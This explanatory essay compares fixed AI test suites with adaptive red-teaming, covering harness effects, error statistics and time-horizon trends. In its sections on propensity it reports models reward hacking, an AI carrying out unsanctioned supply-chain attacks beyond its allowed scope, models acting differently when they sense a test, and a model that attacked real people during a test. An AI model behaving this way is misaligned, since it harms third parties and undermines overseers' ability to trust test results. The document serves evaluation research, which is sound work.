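# Fixed test suites for AI models: comparison, trend tracking and the limits of adaptive search

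## Fixed test suites, adaptive search and the argument between them

A fixed test suite for AI models, commonly called a benchmark, is a collection of tasks, with written rules and a scoring method, that testers give unchanged to every model they examine. AI companies and governments use these suites to find out, among other things, whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm if someone used them. The usual concerns are help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and some kinds of autonomous action. The main alternative is adaptive search, in which the tester probes a model and uses each response to choose the next probe. Many testers do both. The argument is over which kind of result should count more in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

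### The parts of a test

Capture-the-flag tasks, which come from hacking competitions, show how a test of a dangerous capability works. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, reported one model's results on a suite of these tasks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Each task is one *item* and consists of a target system that has a weakness and contains a secret "flag", normally a string of characters. The model has to find the weakness and exploit it to retrieve the flag.

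A language model only produces text, so it cannot attack anything without a *harness* (or scaffold), the software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and enforces the limits of the test. The *grader* decides whether the model has solved the item. If the answer is a flag, the grader can be a line of code that compares two strings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes two other kinds of grader, a second AI model that marks against a rubric and a human expert. An *attempt*, or trial, is one run at an item. It produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The *score* summarizes the results of the attempts. On its harder tasks, the institute gave each model up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, ran five attempts and reported the average success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert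 tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Testers repeat attempts because the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. This multiplies the number of transcripts to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts.

The meaning of a score also depends on how testers combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model solves an item three times in four, it will succeed at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, which is the figure that matters when an attacker can keep trying. A company whose customers rely on an agent will care more about the probability that it succeeds all three times, which is 0.75³, or about 42%. A claim that a model can do a task is therefore ambiguous unless it states the rule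 for combining attempts.

The institute also runs longer tests, because a capture-the-flag task exercises one skill at a time. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint (a saved state of the model) finished in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With only ten attempts each, luck could account for a good part of the gap, but the two results can be compared because both come from the same 32 steps.

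### Versions, elicitation and propensity

A *version* of a suite is a fixed set of items, rules, graders and limits. Any change that could affect scores makes a new version. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends three-part version numbers. The first part changes with the design of the test, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. This scheme is sensible, but fixing a broken grader can also change scores, and then the old and new results come from different tests even though only the third part of the version number has changed. Changing a limit can affect scores too. On "The Last Ones", models kept making progress up to the ceiling of 100 million tokens, so a higher ceiling would probably have raised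 scores on the same 32 steps.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, allow more attempts, or fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). If they skip this work, a low score may reflect a clumsy prompt. But too much elicitation can lead testers to fit their prompts to the particular items, so the network tells them to tune on some items and report results on others.

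A capture-the-flag score measures a capability, but a fixed suite can also measure a *propensity*, which is how often a model behaves in a given way when nothing forces it to. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from an AI security company, includes a suite for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The suite has 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate does not mean that a model can't cheat. Elicitation is useful for measuring capabilities, but it would invalidate this measurement, because testers who push a model into cheating no longer learn how often it cheats unprompted.

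### Three meanings of "adaptive"

*Adaptive search* is testing in which each new test depends on how the model answered earlier ones. The best-known form is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. *CART* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming system, describes the common benchmark as an open loop, in which a tester submits a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and stops. Closing the loop means using an observed failure to decide what to test next.

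The institute's results include a case where adaptive testing would have helped. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial systems. A tester free to adapt could have moved the model past those sections and watched what it did next. But no other model would have taken that test, so there would have been no other results to compare it with.

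People also call testing adaptive when they mean the *renewal of items*. Since 2023, the institute has built harder tests, moving from chat-based probing to capture-the-flag tasks and then to simulated attacks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that developers similarly write harder variants or find new tasks when a benchmark no longer distinguishes between advancing models. These changes come between versions, in response to the whole field, and every model tested on a given version still faces the same items.

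*Computerized adaptive testing* comes from educational measurement. Testers first calibrate a bank of items by estimating each item's difficulty from many people's answers. In the simplest model, a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the item that will sharpen the estimate most, roughly the one the test-taker has an even chance of solving. It stops when the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposed the method as an alternative to static benchmarks, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to medical tests.

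Despite its name, computerized adaptive testing is closer to a fixed suite than to red-teaming. The question bank and the difficulty of each question stay the same, and all scores are on one scale. The method uses fewer questions to estimate a quantity defined in advance, whereas red-teamers look for failures that nobody has listed. Two test-takers may see different questions, which raises a fairness concern that *TestAgent* (2025) mentions but does not try to resolve.

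### How practitioners draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates benchmark evaluations from red-teaming exercises. The Forum describes benchmark evaluations as using standardized criteria so that testers can repeat them and compare results at scale, over time and across models. It describes red-teaming exercises as structured efforts to find flaws, often by acting out a particular kind of attacker, and as good for exploring new risks. Its brief on biological risks makes the same division, calling benchmarks "easily repeatable" and red-team exercises "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish the two by whether the inputs come from an existing set of test data or from a person who produces them by trial and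 error while interacting with the system.

The line between fixed suites and adaptive search is a little less clear than these definitions suggest. A team that replays a stored list of attacks against each new model is using a fixed suite, even if it calls the work red-teaming. Capability testing can also become adaptive when testers adjust prompts to one model's mistakes. The Forum's taxonomy describes what benchmarks are for, but no definition can establish whether a given benchmark delivers comparable results.

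### The case for fixed suites

The argument for fixed suites has five premises.

1. People who decide about models need comparisons, between one model and another and between this year's models and last year's.
2. Such a comparison needs a test that stays the same while the models change.
3. A fixed test suite stays the same.
4. Other people can repeat its results and check how the testers arrived at them.
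5. Adaptive search gives up the constant test, and with it comparison, repetition and much of the checking.

If all five hold, adaptive search cannot replace fixed suites in assessing dangerous capabilities, but fixed suites may still not be enough. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST introduces its draft guidance by warning that such tests cannot meet every objective.

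Companies compare models when deciding whether to release them. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer may conclude that a new model poses acceptable risk because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe. Governments want comparisons too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre and has run on about 30 models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported a White House framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

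However, the Forum also describes assessments that simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by comparing how novices do on a sequence of steps with and without a model's help. A developer can act on the results without ranking the model against others.

If the model and the test both change, nobody can tell which of them changed the score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that a red-team result depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling of trials. A change in any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same. People disagree about how much has to stay constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the same graders and scoring criteria every time, but allows different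 prompts for different models when the aim is to learn what each can do at its best.

Using a fixed suite also doesn't keep the rest of the test setup constant. The network warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It therefore asks testers to keep full transcripts and to record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code and the settings. These records let an outsider check a result, and even a fixed suite may be hard to run again without them.

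The mildest complaint about adaptive search comes from *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which says that red-teaming is often episodic and that a team may not put the same pressure on the next version of a model as it put on the last. Kaur cites earlier work which found that the conditions for comparing systems by attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, are rarely met. Builders of automated red-teaming resist these criticisms. *CART* aims to keep every finding traceable and reproducible, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its search a fixed budget of queries and measures how often a vulnerability can be triggered again. Replaying a successful attack is easier than repeating the search that found it, because the same search will take a different path against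 a different model. Whether adaptive search can support comparisons therefore depends largely on whether a constant procedure and budget can substitute for constant test items.

### Two objections

Critics of fixed suites say that no list of tasks can cover more than a small part of the configuration space, which is all the combinations of tools, harnesses, users and settings in which someone could run a model. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it cannot say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Graders can also mark good solutions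 as failures. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

How much this matters depends on how rare the harm is, as Kaur shows with an example. Suppose we want to know whether a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and a suite of 520 prompts finds none. The likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of that clean result under the two hypotheses, is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, so the clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If the rates were once in 100 and once in 200, the ratio would be about 0.07, and the same result would be strong evidence. Skilled search could do much better on rare harms. If a campaign broke an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one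 10% of the time, a single failed campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the once-in-1,000 comparison. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% rates as an illustration, and nobody has shown that a real campaign separates safe from unsafe models so sharply.

There is some direct evidence that adaptive search finds weaknesses that fixed prompts miss. *CART* compared its adaptive system with replay of a fixed set of prompts in three families of cases, and the adaptive system found weaknesses that the replay did not. But the results depended partly on the automated judges that scored the answers, and the paper recommends using several calibrated judges or human reviewers before drawing broader conclusions about safety.

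The other objection is that developers learn to pass the tests. Test items can leak into training data (contamination), or a developer can train on similar material. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. Slater says that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless. By then, he says, they had reached saturation, meaning that top systems solve nearly everything and scores no longer tell them apart. Armadin sells continuous red-teaming, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is also unclear whether the agents became better hackers, which would mean the benchmarks recorded a real change, or only became better at that sort of puzzle, which would mean the scores no longer measured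 hacking ability. Scores alone cannot show which of the two happened.

Scale and Gray Swan both address the problem by keeping test items from developers and the public. This protects the test but somewhat weakens the premise about repetition, because outsiders cannot rerun a suite without access to its questions.

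## What makes two models' scores comparable

Items in a suite differ in difficulty, so a model can score well partly because it got easy ones. If two models attempt the same items, that luck affects both scores, and much of it cancels when we subtract one from the other. This is the statistical argument for giving every model the same items. Using the same items doesn't guarantee that the rest of the test was the same, however, and the evidence on that point is less favorable to fixed suites.

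### What shared items do to the error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a suite as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. A score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole population. Its standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate, and its variance is the square of the standard error. For the difference between model A's score and model B's score, the variance is

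Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from one sample of items to the next. It is zero if each model gets its own random sample. If both models get the same sample and tend to do worse on the same items, the covariance is positive, which reduces the error in the difference between their scores.

Suppose model A solves 60% of 200 items and model B solves 55%. When each item is marked right or wrong, the variance of a score p on n items is about p(1 − p)/n, so each model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the models took different sets of 200 items, the standard error of the five-point difference is √(3.46² + 3.52²), or about 4.9 points. If they took the same items and their item scores have a correlation of 0.6, we subtract 2 × 0.6 × 3.46 × 3.52 under the square root, and the standard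 error falls to about 3.1 points.

A correlation of about 0.6 would arise if both models solved 95 of the 200 items, neither solved 65, A alone solved 25 and B alone solved 15. The models agree on 160 items, which provide no evidence about which model is better, so the comparison depends on the other 40.

Neither design shows that A is really better, because both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Each interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly −5 to +15 points with separate items and from −1 to +11 with shared ones. If the gap stayed at five points as testers added items, they would need about 300 shared items to exclude zero, compared with about 750 per model if the items were different. Sharing items therefore saves a lot of time on tests where a single attempt can take hours.

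The reduction in standard error depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated. Miller uses two invented models whose scores have correlations of 0.37, 0.50 and 0.64 on three tests. At 0.37, the standard error in the example above would be 3.9 points instead of 3.1. Once Miller allows for the errors, the only statistically significant difference is one model's 2.5-point lead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. A reader who ignored the errors would choose the other model, because it leads by about three points on the other two tests.

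Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a suite needs about 1,000 independent items to detect a true three-point difference four times out of five. Suites for dangerous capabilities are usually much smaller. The study of agent transcripts described earlier, for example, used 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Repeating attempts helps, but only up to a point. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, the smallest difference that testers can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten. On the same assumptions, unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

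Items that share material also provide less information than the same number of independent items. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. A cyber suite with several items built on the same kind of target could have the same problem.

Testing two models on the same items removes noise that affects both, but it doesn't remove an advantage that only one of them has, such as having been trained on some of the items.

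### The same tasks in two harnesses

METR, a research organization that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In January 2026, METR switched its testing software, or harness, from Vivaria, a system it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute (AISI). It changed its set of tasks in the same release, so to isolate the effect of the harness it compared five models on the old tasks in both systems.

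| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR also compared each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those three, even though its time horizon moved by 42 minutes and o3's by only 16. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, and only 14 of the 170 old tasks would take a human eight hours or more. So a few different results on long tasks can move a strong model's horizon a long way without changing its average success rate much.

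The result for o3 also shows why the paired method matters. Comparing the two runs task by task finds a difference, even though their 95% intervals, 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and 39 to 150 in Inspect, overlap almost completely. METR points out that those intervals include the variation from drawing a new set of tasks, so they overstate the noise between two runs on the same set. The task-by-task comparison excludes that variation.

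The five models rank in the same order under both harnesses, but the sizes of the gaps between them are less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. The errors are too wide for us to be sure that the ratio really changed, but the two figures give quite different impressions of how far apart the models are.

METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. But when it ran three of the models on the new tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, the differences were very small. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The effect of a harness can therefore depend on the tasks as well as the model, so testers can't measure it once and correct every later score by the same amount.

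A much larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same semi-private set of games, both published on the same day.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model writes its own visible notes and carries them forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it compresses the earlier part (*compaction*) so the model can keep using its previous work.

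The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter, a difference of about 36 points. At "high", two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, a difference of about 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less.

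The choice of harness also affected whether the test could separate one effort setting from another. Astra's scores at its six settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter, where scores were too close to 100% to differ much. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. In the adapter that 18-point gap disappeared, and low reasoning scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be noise.

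Comparisons between scores from different harnesses mean very little. The figures that spread after Astra's launch were its 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9% as the model's score. TNW admits that it printed both figures without mentioning that Sol's came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points come from giving Astra a different harness, but readers of TNW's article could not tell how much of the lead came from the model.

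### One harness for all, or the best one for each

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which also cut its text output to about a sixth. OpenAI's explanation is that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and ships them that way in its products, and it recommends comparing models under those settings.

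ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. Its shared minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it leaves the model to decide what is worth remembering, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to do. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels each one.

Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. Someone who wants to compare models surrounded by the same simple software should use the common harness, since a difference in scores then can't be due to one company having built better memory tools. To learn what a model can do when used by people who understand it, a tester should use the best harness available for that model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the second kind of score, but that score is also closer to what its customers get.

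However, using the same harness for two models can still favor one of them. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than a model that never retained it. A shared limit on computing can also skew the comparison, because a low cap makes a model that would have made good use of a longer run look too weak. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

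Testers who give each model its best harness have to decide when they have tried hard enough, and they will rarely try equally hard for every model. A company knows its own model better than an outsider does, and a model that has been on the market for a year has had more people looking for ways to use it. Allowing every model the same budget of queries or working hours doesn't ensure that the work is equally skilful. Outsiders may also be unable to see everything that happened, since the reasoning state that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

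Best-effort testing should usually take priority when testers want to know whether a model could do harm, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best. Suppose Astra's scores had come from a test of hacking ability. Testers who saw only its Standard score might have judged the model to be below a danger threshold that it could cross with two changes of settings. The common harness is still better for deciding whether this year's model is more capable than last year's, because otherwise the improvement may come from the testers' software.

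Best-effort scores are also only lower bounds. In December 2026, AISI published results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's warning that such results show only a model's minimum capability. Better software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results.

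When one model's lower bound is higher than another's, the second model may still be more capable but have had worse elicitation. A contrast as sharp as the one on Zero Energy makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since a better harness might have got Sol through too. A gap of a few points between two best-effort scores is much weaker evidence that one model is more capable.

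The Zero Energy test also had a fault. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network. It affects the comparison between models less, provided the fault was there for all of them, because a test can be easier than intended and still rank the models correctly. The ranking could be misleading if only some of the models were able to notice and use the fault.

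There is no single correct harness, but reporting both the system tested and the conditions of the test avoids most of the confusion. Carro and colleagues separate a system's identity (its name, version and any fine-tuning) from its *operational context*, which includes the settings, tools, means of access and limits on computing. A score belongs to the combination, so "Astra scored 99.9%" is incomplete without the operational context.

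### Comparing how two models behave

Comparisons of propensity also depend on the test conditions. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of how often OpenAI's models attacked outsiders during a hacking test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios, each with a difficult cybersecurity challenge and instructions on which systems the tested model was allowed to attack. In the scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers recorded whether the model targeted software maintained by people unconnected to the challenge. Tampering with software that the real target uses is called a *supply-chain attack*.

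Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although it faced a smaller set of scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. No real systems were involved, because another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the responses to the tested model's commands.

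Chance can't explain the 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol. The five runs of each scenario probably resemble each other, so they form the kind of cluster Miller warns about. In the worst case, all five would always end the same way, leaving only 100 independent observations for each model. Even then, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and using the same scenarios for both models could make it smaller.

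Part of the gap could be a difference in skill. Souly and colleagues count how many runs reached the final stage of an attack, and models sometimes got stuck at an earlier stage until the budget ran out. A model that is just as willing to attack but less competent would therefore get a lower rate. They also report that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol in general, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Because some runs stalled, both rates are lower bounds for these scenarios.

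The two models' test conditions also differed somewhat. Each scenario had a fixed starting point, but the simulating model made up what happened next in response to the tested model's actions, and could occasionally go back and try a different approach. Whenever a model asked its operator a question, the harness automatically replied that it should proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automatic reply as permission. Sol never asked, so the automatic reply affected only Astra, even though the harness was the same for both models. A human operator who said no might have reduced Astra's attack rate, but Astra also attacked in many runs without asking anyone, and sometimes went ahead after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

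The wording of the instructions greatly affected the attack rate. In the same ten scenarios, Astra performed supply-chain attacks in 26 of 50 runs (52%), but in only 4 of 49 (8%) when the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Comparing one model's rate under the first wording with another's under the second would mostly measure the effect of that line. The four attacks that occurred despite such a plain instruction are still worrying.

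Souly and colleagues regard *simulation awareness* as the main limitation. A model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently because nobody can get hurt in one, and the researchers believe this may have caused some of Astra's attacks. If Astra recognizes simulations more often than Sol, the two models are responding to different situations even though they were given the same scenario.

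The institute met this problem in a later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why a model from Anthropic had attacked real people during one of the institute's own tests. The researchers left Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Recognition can also make a model look better. They think Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over earlier Anthropic models may be partly due to its noticing more often that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), which generally led models not to attack. Testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score, because they can't assume it shifts every score in the same direction.

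The same investigation shows how a comparison can change with the wording of a question. The researchers asked seven models about the person they were attacking and compared the answers with what the models then did. When asked whether the attack would harm real people, six often said yes and attacked anyway. When asked only whether the person was real, three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A suite with only the second question would have made the problem look half as widespread.

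OpenAI's own tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra that the model is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Its safety overview adds that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions, such as making transactions without approval or getting around controls. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't contradict AISI's. A model could be more careful in everyday work and still be more dangerous when it faces a hard hacking problem, has run out of legitimate options and seems to have a way onto the internet. AISI modelled its scenarios on past incidents and wrote them to bring out this behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use. To decide which model is safer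 overall, we would need to know how often each kind of situation comes up and how bad the consequences are, which AISI's two rates don't measure.

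## Trend lines and what happens when a suite is nearly solved

A percentage score is a poor unit for tracking progress over several years, because it depends on how hard the items are and can't rise above 100%. METR's time horizon addresses the first problem by converting scores into human working time, which puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. It still has a ceiling, because estimates of a model's time horizon become very uncertain once the model solves nearly all the longest tasks in a suite. METR reached that point in 2026.

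### From task times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The version of the suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a human from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. If several people complete a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

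The model being tested attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β to each model's results separately. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is nearly the same as the one for computerized adaptive testing given earlier, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty.

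Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length. The curve predicts that it will succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, 67% on two-hour tasks, 33% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Real results are less smooth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

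METR calculates its confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. It repeatedly draws a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within them and attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR also weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

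The last step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line through the models that were the best available when they were released. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or 7.5 doublings at one every 4.7 months.

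When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. The horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and the hours are how long they would take someone with little prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire.

### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need some tasks that it usually completes and some that it usually fails. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% length is beyond the range of the suite, and the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate.

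Suppose the longest group in a suite consists of five 16-hour tasks, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling of task length. A model that solves three of the five has odds of success of 3 to 2. The natural logarithm of those odds is 0.41, and dividing by 0.7 puts the horizon 0.58 doublings above 16 hours, at about 24 hours. If the model solves one more task, the odds are 4 to 1, the logarithm is 1.39 and the horizon is about 63 hours, 2.6 times the previous estimate. If it solves all five, this group sets no upper limit on the horizon. In the middle of the range, there might be 40 tasks of about the same length, and solving 21 instead of 20 would raise the estimate by only about 10%.

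The example exaggerates in one way, because METR fits the curve to every task in the suite and the shorter tasks help constrain it. But a shallower slope makes the problem worse. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a slope of only about 0.4 per doubling. At that slope, the fourth task in the example would multiply the estimate by more than five.

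As in Miller's example, repeating attempts helps only up to a point. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the pairs of model and task in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They calculated that this figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at each of five long tasks therefore provide much less information than 40 attempts at different tasks.

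METR's published intervals show the effect. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that the upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described the suite as nearly saturated, only a month after expanding it. On May 8 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

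As the data become sparse, small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized large values of β. Such penalties are a common way to keep a fitted curve from following noise too closely (*regularization*), but this one made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve fitted to those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The figures METR published in January, including those in the harness comparison above, predate the correction.

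Alexander Barry, who explained the mistake in a research note for METR, also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. He focused on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the suite's limit.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
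| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

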